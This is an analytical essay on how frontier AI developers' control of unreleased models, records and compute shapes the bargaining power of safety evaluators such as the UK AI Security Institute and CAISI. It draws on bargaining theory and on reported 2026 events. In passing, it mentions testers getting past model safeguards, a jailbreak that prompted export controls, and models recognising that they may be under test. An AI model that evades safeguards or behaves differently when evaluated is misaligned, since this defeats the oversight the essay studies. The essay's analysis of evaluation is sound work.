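# How dependence on a few developers affects the bargaining power of shared AI safety bodies

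## The bodies, the developers and what passes between them

Shared AI safety bodies are organisations that evaluate or oversee the AI systems of several developers on behalf of governments, the public or the developers as a group. Most of them date from 2023 or later. They try to find out what a new AI model can do, how it might cause harm and whether its developer's safety claims are accurate. To do this, they need models, records and computing power that belong largely to the companies they examine. Those companies can often refuse, so the bodies have to negotiate. A body's bargaining power is its ability to get the terms it wants on how deep an evaluation goes, when it takes place, what the public gets to read and what the developer does afterwards.

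Governments run the best-known bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests the most capable models and works with regulators and with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026). Its American counterpart sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. It has had three names in three years: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name matches an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the order directed the executive branch to write "super intelligence"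 instead of "artificial intelligence". Most of the centre's dealings with developers are under the name CAISI.

METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio are private evaluators that began as nonprofits. METR measures how long and complex a task an AI agent can finish on its own, Apollo Research checks whether models deceive their users, and SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Some private evaluators now do embedded evaluation, working inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Developers set up industry forums themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to compare safety practices and share information about threats, and its members fund it. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. They depend on legislation,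 and one draft bill in Congress would have CAISI license them.

### The developers

The safety bodies negotiate with frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Five American companies have testing agreements with CAISI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026, The Next Web credited those five with the vast majority of frontier development worldwide. That estimate is generous, since it leaves little room for Meta or the Chinese developers, but a fuller list would still be short. A slightly different group signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, made up of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN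 #83*). Microsoft is not among the signatories, and CAISI's announcements of 2024 and May 2026 do not mention Meta.

Each developer is the only source of its own unreleased models, and this matters more than the small number of developers. Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can subscribe to it like any other customer, but only the developer can supply an unreleased version or one without safeguards. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and test the models without permission.

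### What an evaluation uses

Either side can request an evaluation. A developer close to a launch may ask an institute to test its model for dangerous abilities, or an institute may ask for a model it knows is coming. Once the two agree on confidentiality, the evaluator needs the model, data and records about it, compute, and money.

The most important thing developers provide is the model itself. Evaluators want it before release, because afterwards the public already has access to any dangerous ability, and they want it in a form that doesn't hide what it can do. A commercial chatbot will usually refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen. That refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that attempt, but not whether the model knows the answer or whether a cleverer prompt or a thief with a copy of the model could extract it. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced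 safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

Test scores are hard to interpret without records showing whether the model saw the test questions during training and whether the version tested is the one customers will get. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A check of the final booking may find nothing wrong, and only the whole sequence of steps would reveal a serious mistake along the way. Evaluators can log an agent's actions on their own test machines, but some developers withhold the raw text of a model's reasoning from outside users. Training records, internal test results and the documents behind a launch decision also stay private unless the company shares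 them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors see model internals, training processes, governance records and how a company allocates its computing power, and that they interview staff. They argue that testing a model in isolation can mislead, because risk also comes from the software, hardware and management around it.

Every test run uses compute, which the developer also supplies when the model's parameters stay on its servers. A usage cap can then reduce the size of a test that repeats hundreds of long tasks. The safety bodies spend their money mostly on staff. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, while a private evaluator may rely on donations, fees from the companies it examines, or both.

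After the evaluation, the evaluator drafts a report, which the developer commonly reads to correct errors and flag secrets. A contract may also give the developer the right to redact information from the public version. The findings may then appear in the evaluator's own report or in the system card, the document a developer issues with a new model, or they may stay private.

### What the parties bargain over

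Nearly every step of that sequence is open to negotiation. Brundage and colleagues write that developers typically grant outsiders access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. Several of the paper's authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which gives them both an interest in deeper access and first-hand knowledge of these contracts.

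The evaluator's time for testing runs from the day testing starts to the day the developer wants to launch. In three days, an evaluator can run tests it has already built. In a month, it can write new tests for abilities it did not expect, and the developer has time to fix the problems it finds. But each extra week could delay the launch while the developer is competing with four or five rivals.

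Depth is harder to measure. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out material deception by the company, though neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving deeper access, because a leak of model internals could help a competitor or an attacker. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details should remain confidential. They suggest borrowing methods from other industries, such as showing the most sensitive material on site to part of the audit team under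 a strict non-disclosure agreement.

Publication raises the same worry, since a report on how testers broke a safeguard also shows others how to break it. But a developer may also want to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't always tell the two motives apart. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public summaries or redacted reports, and giving the full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

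The remaining item is whether the developer must act on what the evaluator finds. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires that an outside body be able to observe conduct, demand a justification for it and impose consequences. An evaluator with full access to a model and no say over its launch can observe and perhaps ask for reasons, but it cannot impose consequences.

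### The American agreements

CAISI's voluntary agreements are the standard example of such a bargain. On 29 August 2024 the centre, then still the US AI Safety Institute, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set up a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, looked for enforcement terms and found none. The full text was not public, and the announcement did not define an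 actionable finding or set any consequence for ignoring one.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It had also completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. According to NIST, the agreements also support testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across the government. This gives the centre something to offer developers, because a developer would struggle to arrange such testing itself.

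The centre cannot delay or block a release, has no subpoena power, and deals with companies that may withdraw at any time, according to The Next Web. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in its own model could lawfully skip the test and launch anyway. The same article says companies still sign because they would rather show cooperation than face legislation. The strength of that motive depends on the threat of legislation, and the administration has said that it prefers light regulation.

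The Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website within a week; Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* could give no reason. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", a group of early users. The order gives no criteria for choosing these partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake.

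The administration finished the detailed framework by early August and has kept it confidential. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on the draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of reporting by Axios. American agencies routinely take comments from the firms they oversee, but usually in public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

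CAISI's own position weakened over the same months. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November it had no permanent head, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

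An episode that June qualifies the statement that the government cannot stop a release. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and access to Mythos reopened for some companies and agencies only after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*. The government therefore had strong leverage, but CAISI, which is part of the same department, did not hold it. According to Transformer, the centre's head was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, but their evaluations appear to have had little influence on the outcome.

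As far as the public record shows, the agreements were still voluntary and still covered five companies in early November 2026. How they fit with the new framework is unclear.

### What the evidence has to settle

These are weak terms for an overseer, but dependence on developers may not be the cause. The reported order to stop publishing came from the administration, so CAISI's missing reports are poor evidence of corporate pressure. The UK institute also depends on these companies and lacks regulatory powers. Yet by Transformer's reading, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have passed findings to the companies in classified form, which a public card would omit. Still, the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, and a developer gains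 more by giving it access.

Developers can have their own reasons for wanting capable testers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase funding and support for the American centre, which suggests that it sees testing as more than a burden.

The evidence therefore has to show whether a body that needs a developer's models, records, compute or money gets worse terms than it would if it didn't need them, and if so, how. A developer might refuse a request or threaten to leave. It might shop around for a lenient evaluator, a practice that Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent. Or the body might ask for less than it wants, to protect its access to the next model. This self-restraint will be the hardest of these to document, even if it is common, because refusals sometimes reach the press but a request that an evaluator decided not to make leaves almost no trace.

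## A bargaining model of dependence

Power is a property of a relationship, so calling a company powerful means little without saying over whom. Emerson (1962) built a sociological theory on this observation in *Power-Dependence Relations*. If A controls something that B wants, A can influence B by granting or withholding it, so A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, or P_AB = D_BA. B's dependence rises with how much B wants the thing and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. For example, an evaluator that wants to test an unreleased model depends heavily on its developer, while a researcher who studies only other companies' open-weight models hardly depends on that developer.

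The same equation applies in the other direction, since the developer may also want something from the evaluator. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that the evaluator's dependence on the developer is 9 and the developer's dependence on the evaluator is 6. The developer then has a power advantage of 3, but each side has considerable influence over the other. If the figures were 3 and 0, the developer would have the same advantage, but the evaluator would have no influence over it.

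Emerson defined power as the resistance that one party could overcome in another, so power can exist without anyone using it. It becomes visible only when the stronger party asks for something the weaker one would rather refuse. An evaluator that requests only what a developer will readily give may never be refused, but the developer still has as much power over it. Emerson also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving way hurts less. Evaluators who come to think of three days as a normal length for a test have done this, and they feel less pressure but remain just as exposed to the next demand.

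### Four ways to restore balance

Emerson used a story about children to explain how an unequal relationship can become more equal. A and B are each other's only playmates, and they take turns. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now has an alternative and B doesn't, so A slowly comes to dominate B.

B can respond in four ways. B can lose interest in playing, or find other playmates. B can make A value the friendship more by giving A status, as Emerson called it, since prestige means a lot to the person who receives it and is easy to give. Or B and C can act together, so that A can't turn to one of them as an alternative to the other.

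A safety body has the same four choices. It can give up goals that require a developer's help, although this may mean giving up part of its job. It can test models it can obtain without permission. It can make its assessment something developers want. It can also agree on terms with other evaluators, so that a developer can't turn to a lenient one.

Emerson reported two experiments that fit the theory. People conformed more to a group when they had invested more in it, and less when other groups accepted them. Both experiments studied small groups, which are very different from contracts between companies and institutes. The theory also predicts only the direction of an effect.

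Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied the idea to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. They distinguished how much of a resource an organisation uses from how critical it is. An office spends little on electricity but can't work without it. Similarly, access to a model may take up little or none of an evaluator's budget, yet the evaluation can be impossible without it.

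Pfeffer and Salancik also wrote that an organisation is more likely to give in to an outside demand if the other side controls a critical resource it can't get elsewhere, if the organisation controls nothing equally critical to the other side, and if the demand doesn't conflict with those of others it relies on. The last condition matters for government institutes, which need developers' cooperation but also answer to ministers and legislators. Companies often manage dependence by forming alliances with a supplier or buying it. Merging with a developer wouldn't help a safety body, because it would no longer be an outside evaluator of that developer.

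### Dividing the gains from a deal

To quantify these effects, economists often use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Nash assumed two rational bargainers of equal skill, each able to compare accurately how much it wants different outcomes (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, 1989).

Suppose an agreement between a safety body and a developer is worth V in total. If the talks fail, the body gets d_B and the developer gets d_D. These are their disagreement payoffs. Let x be what the body gets from an agreement, which leaves V − x for the developer. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two gains over disagreement, (x − d_B)(V − x − d_D). The product is largest when the gains are equal, so each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the agreement adds:

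body's payoff = d_B + ½(V − d_B − d_D)

Suppose V = 100. The body can do nothing useful without access, so d_B = 0, while the developer can get 60 by launching untested, so d_D = 60. Agreement adds 40, which they split equally, leaving the body with 20 and the developer with 80. Now suppose a law reduces the developer's payoff from launching untested to 10. Agreement then adds 90, and the body gets 45. If the body also finds other work worth 20 to it, agreement adds 70, and the body gets 20 plus 35, or 55. Its payoff has almost tripled, although its staff negotiate no better and the evaluation is worth the same.

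These payoffs represent the terms of a deal, which need not involve money. For the evaluator, a payoff of 20 might mean three days with a safeguarded model and a summary that the developer edits, while a payoff of 55 might mean a month with an unsafeguarded model and a report that the evaluator controls. Terms are harder to divide neatly than money, however, because the two sides may value them differently. An extra week may matter a great deal to the evaluator and make no difference to the developer if the launch is already delayed. In exchange, the evaluator may agree to keep secret a detail it had no wish to publish. Such trades increase V, which the formula treats as fixed.

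Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, offers an intuition for the equal split. Whoever has the larger share loses more if the talks collapse, and so has less reason to be tough. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, derived Nash's solution from models in which two sides take turns making offers. The two sides want to settle either because delay makes a deal worth less to them or because the talks might break down. As those pressures become very small, the outcome approaches Nash's.

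In the simplest case of bargaining with delay, both sides get nothing without a deal, and each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal to a fraction δ of what it was. The side making the offer keeps a share s and offers the other side just enough that it gains nothing by refusing. If the other side refused, it would make the next offer and keep s one round later, which is worth δs today. So s = 1 − δs, which gives s = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the side that makes the first offer gets about 53 per cent, and as the rounds get shorter, the split approaches half and half.

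The side that loses less from delay gets the larger share. If each week of delay loses the body a fraction r_B of the deal's value and the developer a fraction r_D, the body's share approaches r_D/(r_B + r_D). If the developer loses 3 per cent a week and the body loses 1 per cent, the body gets three quarters, and if the rates are reversed it gets one quarter. Who loses more from delay depends largely on whether the launch has to wait for the test. Under the American voluntary agreements it doesn't, so slow talks reduce the evaluator's testing time without delaying the launch. A rule that held back the launch until the test was over would shift most of the loss from delay to the developer.

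### When a threat to leave counts

The formula can mislead because a party can collect some disagreement payoffs during the talks but others only by ending them. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, explains the difference with the sale of a house. Economists call living in the house an inside option because the owner benefits from it while negotiating with a buyer. They call another buyer's offer an outside option because the owner can collect that money only by ending talks with the first buyer.

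An inside option enters the formula as a disagreement payoff. An outside option matters only if it is better than what its holder would get by staying, in which case the other side has to match it but needn't offer more. If it is worse, the other side can ignore a threat to use it, because the threat is a bluff.

Wickelgren analyzes a case based on an Oklahoma lawsuit. A miner has promised to put back the topsoil on a farmer's land, which would cost the miner $30,000 but be worth only $8,000 to the farmer. Releasing the miner from the promise would save $22,000 overall. Wickelgren argues that the farmer would get only $8,000 for the release, rather than the $19,000 that an equal split of the saving would give. Once the miner restores the soil, the farmer has nothing left to sell, so the miner can offer $8,000 and wait, and the farmer can do no better than accept. He contrasts this with a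 coal supplier whose customer must keep buying every month. The supplier keeps earning its profit while it negotiates over ending the contract, so it can hold out for a share of what the customer would save.

The safety body's share changes if each side can collect its disagreement payoff only by leaving the negotiation. Two equally patient sides with no such payoff would split 100 evenly. The developer's payoff from leaving is 60, which is more than 50, so it gets 60 and the body gets 40. After the law cuts that payoff to 10, neither side would want to leave, so each gets 50 and the body's payoff of 20 from leaving makes no difference.

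| Situation | Developer's payoff without a deal | Body's payoff without a deal | Body's share if both collect these payoffs during talks | Body's share if collecting them ends the talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer may launch untested | 60 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| A law makes that costly | 10 | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| The body also has other useful work | 10 | 20 | 55 | 50 |

Launching without a test has features of both. For a single model it is an outside option, because it ends any chance of testing that model before release. But most developers negotiate over a series of models, and a developer that launches one untested can keep negotiating over the next, much as the coal supplier keeps delivering. For a standing agreement, then, the body's position is probably closer to 20 than to 40.

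A body's work on open-weight models is an inside option, since it can continue during any negotiation. Whether this helps the body depends on how much the developer could get by launching without a test. Suppose a deal is worth 100, the body gets 20 from its other work while it talks, and the developer gets nothing until it either agrees or launches. If the developer could not launch untested, they would split the deal 60 to 40 in the body's favour. A developer that could get 60 by launching untested would insist on 60, leaving the body with 40, the same as it would have had without the other work. If the developer could get only 10 by launching, the body would keep its 60. A body's own alternatives may therefore achieve little until launching untested becomes less attractive to the developer.

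Some experimental evidence supports treating the two kinds of option differently. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) found that people's bargains fitted the outside-option rule better than the usual method, which treats every alternative as a disagreement payoff. According to Wickelgren, the subjects were London School of Economics students who had never studied bargaining theory. They knew how much they were dividing, which an institute and a developer often don't.

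The theory is also sensitive to small changes in procedure. A survey by Binmore and colleagues describes a version in which a party can leave straight after the other side rejects its offer, as in a quick deal over the telephone. That party can then present an offer as final, and the threat to leave works in some of the model's outcomes and fails in others. In another version, each side pays a fixed cost per round of delay, and the side with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the gain, however small the difference. The direction of the effects is therefore more trustworthy than the exact share the model predicts for each side.

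### How the number of parties changes the split

Nash's formula covers two parties. For more than two, economists often use the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to the group. One way to calculate it is to imagine the parties arriving one at a time in random order. The party whose arrival makes the deal possible gets credit for the deal's full value, and each party's share is the proportion of orders in which it gets that credit.

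Suppose a safety body plans a joint report on n developers, of the kind METR has produced, and the report can go ahead only if at least k of them take part. The body and the developers arrive in random order, and the body gets the credit if at least k developers arrive before it. The body is equally likely to arrive in any of the n + 1 positions, and n + 1 − k of those positions have at least k developers ahead of it, so its share is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

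With four developers, the body's share is 0.8 if it needs only one of them, 0.4 if it needs three and 0.2 if it needs all four. In the last case each developer also gets 0.2, because any developer can block the report, as can the body. Announcing beforehand that the report will appear with three participants would double the body's share from 0.2 to 0.4, but it might mean publishing without the developer that has the most to hide.

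The number of developers matters much less if the body evaluates each one separately. When a test of one company's model has the same value whatever the other companies do, the Shapley value splits that value evenly between the body and that company, however many companies there are. But developers are poor substitutes for one another, so a body that loses access to one can't make up for it by doing more tests on another. Some lessons carry over, such as a way of breaking safeguards that works on several models, but a clean result for one company's model is little evidence of whether another company's model can help someone build a weapon.

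Evaluators are often easier to replace. Suppose one developer needs an evaluation from any one of m equally suitable evaluators. The developer gets the credit unless it arrives first, so its share is m/(m + 1). With three evaluators, the developer gets 0.75 and the evaluators split the remaining 0.25, or about 0.08 each. If the three bargain as one, only two parties remain, and the evaluators' joint share rises to 0.5.

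Even 0.25 may be optimistic. Binmore and colleagues consider a seller with one item and two buyers who value it equally, which is the same situation with m = 2. The Shapley value gives the seller two thirds. The core, a solution that allows only divisions no group could improve on by making its own deal, gives the seller everything. The buyer who would otherwise miss out always has a reason to bid slightly more, until nothing is left to gain. Evaluators who compete for access by accepting slightly easier terms are in the same position. Which prediction is closer depends on details such as whether the developer can take competing offers at once or must negotiate with one evaluator at a time.

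Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, reached a similar conclusion about who should join forces in trade unions. In their model, two groups of workers organise together if the firm could use one in place of the other, and separately if it needs both. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, derived a general condition for when players gain by merging under bargaining rules such as the Shapley value.

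Developers have the most to gain from negotiating as a bloc when a safety body could manage without some of them. If a joint report needs only one of four developers, they get a combined 0.2 when they negotiate separately and 0.5 as a bloc. If the report needs all four, forming a bloc reduces their combined share from 0.8 to 0.5, because it turns four vetoes into one.

How easily a developer can replace an evaluator depends on what it wants from the evaluation. If it wants to know whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, few organisations have the expertise, and only a government can offer testing against classified information. Any respected organisation may do if the developer just wants to say in a system card that outsiders tested the model.

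### Tools built around one developer

Dependence can also grow after an agreement begins. When one party makes an investment that is useful mainly with one partner, it can't get the money back by leaving, so the partner can demand better terms. Economists call this problem hold-up, and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) is a standard work in the field. The textbook example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors, although economists still argue about what happened between the two companies.

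An evaluator makes this kind of investment when it writes software for one developer's internal systems or trains staff to read its records. In the earlier case with V = 100, d_B = 0 and d_D = 60, the body gets 20. Suppose new tools would cost the body 20 and raise V to 130 by making a better evaluation possible. The tools would add more value than they cost, but the body's payoff would rise only to 35, a gain of 15. If the body expects this, it won't build the tools unless the developer shares the cost or commits to terms in advance.

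Tools that also work elsewhere are a better investment. If the same spending gives the body an inside option worth 20, because the tools also work on open-weight models, its payoff rises to 45, a gain of 25 for the 20 it spent. A body that drops its other projects to concentrate on one developer weakens its bargaining position, since each point lost from the value of its alternatives lowers its payoff in the next negotiation by half a point.

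Embedded evaluation probably carries the highest risk of hold-up. Evaluators who work inside a company learn its systems in detail, and much of what they learn has no use anywhere else. Developers also invest in the relationship by vetting the outside staff, building secure access for them and teaching them how the company works, and they would have to repeat much of this for a replacement. But a developer would probably lose less than the evaluators if the arrangement ended, because it can keep selling its products for a while without the evaluation.

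### What developers need from evaluators

Developers also need evaluators, although the examples so far mostly put the developer in the stronger position. A company's own claim that its model is safe persuades few people who doubt it. If customers, insurers or legislators want an outside opinion, launching without one is less attractive, and d_D falls without any new law. The wish to head off legislation, which helped bring companies into the American agreements, also lowers d_D.

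The developer also has an interest in the evaluator's independence. An assessment that always comes out favourable is uninformative, so a developer that pushes an evaluator into very weak terms also reduces what it gets from the deal. The model omits this effect because it treats V as fixed. But the effect restrains the developer only if outsiders can tell a deep evaluation from a shallow one. If they see the evaluator's name but not the conditions under which it worked, three days of testing can give the developer much of the credibility of a month's.

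When a developer and an evaluator deal with each other repeatedly, both have a reason to behave well. Suppose the developer could gain 30 by cutting one evaluation short, but would then lose 10 in every later round because the evaluator trusts it less. If the developer values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, its future loss is 10 × δ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, the loss is 90, which exceeds the gain, so the developer keeps its word. With δ = 0.7, perhaps because the developer doubts that the evaluator will still exist in two years, the loss is only about 23, so it cuts the evaluation short.

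The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator that is considering publishing an unwelcome result and fears losing access to the next model. But if the developer can easily replace the evaluator, repeated dealings can make the evaluator more cautious while hardly affecting the developer. A developer with three evaluators to choose from loses little when one walks away, while that evaluator loses access to all of the company's future models.

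A developer often knows more than the evaluator about what a test will find. One that expects an embarrassing result has more to gain by refusing the test, and the evaluator can't easily tell this motive from an honest worry about leaks. Binmore and colleagues note that economists mainly use such hidden information to explain why rational bargainers fail to agree. Nash's formula leaves it out, so it predicts a deal whenever there is something to gain from one.

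Some bodies also care more about telling the truth than about keeping access, and for them a misleading evaluation may be worse than none. A developer might offer a test only on condition that it can remove any finding from the report. A body that judges itself by the number of models it tests will probably accept, but one that would be ashamed to put its name to the result is better off refusing. The developer knows this, so the refusal is credible. Such a body may still need access badly, since it has no other way to find out the truth about an unreleased model, and its only strength is that it will refuse access on some terms.

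A body can try to make this position permanent by writing minimum terms into its charter or publishing them. Such commitments strongly affect bargaining when they hold, but they are hard to make, because a body that could quietly waive its rule will come under pressure to do so. They are also risky, because if the developer has committed just as firmly to terms the body can't accept, there is no deal and the developer launches a model the body has never tested.

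## Access to unreleased models

A safety body that loses a donor can look for another, and one that is short of computing power can rent some, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. Delays also matter more for access than for funding. A grant can still pay salaries if it arrives three weeks late, but if access is delayed that long, customers may already be using the model with any faults the evaluator would have found.

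Safety bodies that don't get a model before launch can less reliably fall back on subscribing afterwards, because developers now keep some of their most capable models off the open market. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos model. A body without early access therefore could not get the model by subscribing after launch. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to general customers the same day, but with safeguards that it relaxes in Mythos.

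### Less access without a refusal

A developer can also agree to a test and then give the evaluator much less access than it needs. The simplest way is to deliver the model late, which needn't be deliberate, since developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch. An evaluator that accepts an early version has time to work, but its findings may not hold for the released model. If it waits for the final version, it may have only a few days to test it.

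A short testing window makes it easier to miss a dangerous ability. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave an early version of Mythos ten attempts at a simulated 32-step network attack, and the model completed it in three of them. If its true success rate is 30 per cent, an evaluator with time for only three attempts would have about a 34 per cent chance (0.7³) of seeing no success, compared with about 3 per cent for ten attempts.

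Single attempts are also getting longer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours on the institute's newest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. An evaluator with three days of access would finish only one such attempt if it ran them one after another. It could run many at once only if the developer allowed that much traffic. It would also need to have built the test before the model arrived, since Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

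The developer may instead supply a weaker version of the model, or a version with a tight usage limit. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, used a median of 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per run on Zero Energy. A cap of 50 million would have cut short at least half of the runs, and an unwary reader would have mistaken those runs for failures. The institute also ran both models with their safeguards disabled, so refusals did not hide what the models could do.

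Evaluators also lose information when they can see a model's behavior but not its written reasoning or the design of its safeguards. The reasoning can show that a failed attack nearly worked, or that the model treated the situation as a possible test. Without details of the safeguards, testers have to work out by trial and error what a filter blocks, which uses up the time available for testing. The AI Security Institute has credited Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it this deeper access, including safeguard details and tools that the public can't use.

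These arrangements look much the same from outside. A minister told Parliament that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, according to a transcript from Westminster Brief. This could mean a month with a model without safeguards or a much shallower exchange. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, points out in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that there is no agreed standard for access. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. RUSI also accepts that developers have sound reasons to grade access, such as vetting the people who receive a model without safeguards and controlling where they use it. Restricting access is therefore only weak evidence of bad faith, although it does make the test less rigorous.

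### How Britain's institute gained its access

Press reports in 2024 said that most leading developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the pre-release access it had asked for. That May, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, questioned a system that let the government test a model only if its developer agreed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

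The system stayed voluntary, but access became routine. CEPA, a Washington think tank, counted more than 30 frontier models that the institute had evaluated by August 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's tests before release had found dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute therefore got models for most of this period despite lacking legal powers. Developers benefited too, because the institute told them about faults while they could still fix them.

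The institute's greatest success came in April 2026 with the first Mythos model. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The UK government used the findings in an open letter to business leaders, telling them that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model the institute had assessed, and that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

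Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords debate in which a minister said the institute had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, before their release. One peer replied that the testers had found ways around the safeguards, including some that could extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched the models anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay a launch. The minister answered that the government had given companies advice on protecting themselves, but did not take up the request. It is unclear from the exchange whether Anthropic had fixed the faults by launch day.

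### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. RUSI reported that Anthropic could not easily separate Americans from everyone else, so it suspended both models for all customers. One peer said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

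The government cited national security. It had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, and disagreed with Anthropic about how serious it was. Another peer defended the decision as an urgent response to a security flaw, made under the only legislation available. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 15 June that cybersecurity experts were already pressing Washington to reverse the decision. The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Russian by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika (*Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*). Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

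The order came too late to prevent the British tests, but it took effect within hours, and its wording made no exception for an allied government's evaluators. Until then the institute had mainly worried about whether a developer would cooperate, but now the order might prevent even a willing developer from doing so.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The Financial Times first reported that Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before the model's September launch, although comparable American organisations did get access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had been excluded from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that officials in London feared reviews of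 frontier AI would become "the sole province of Washington".

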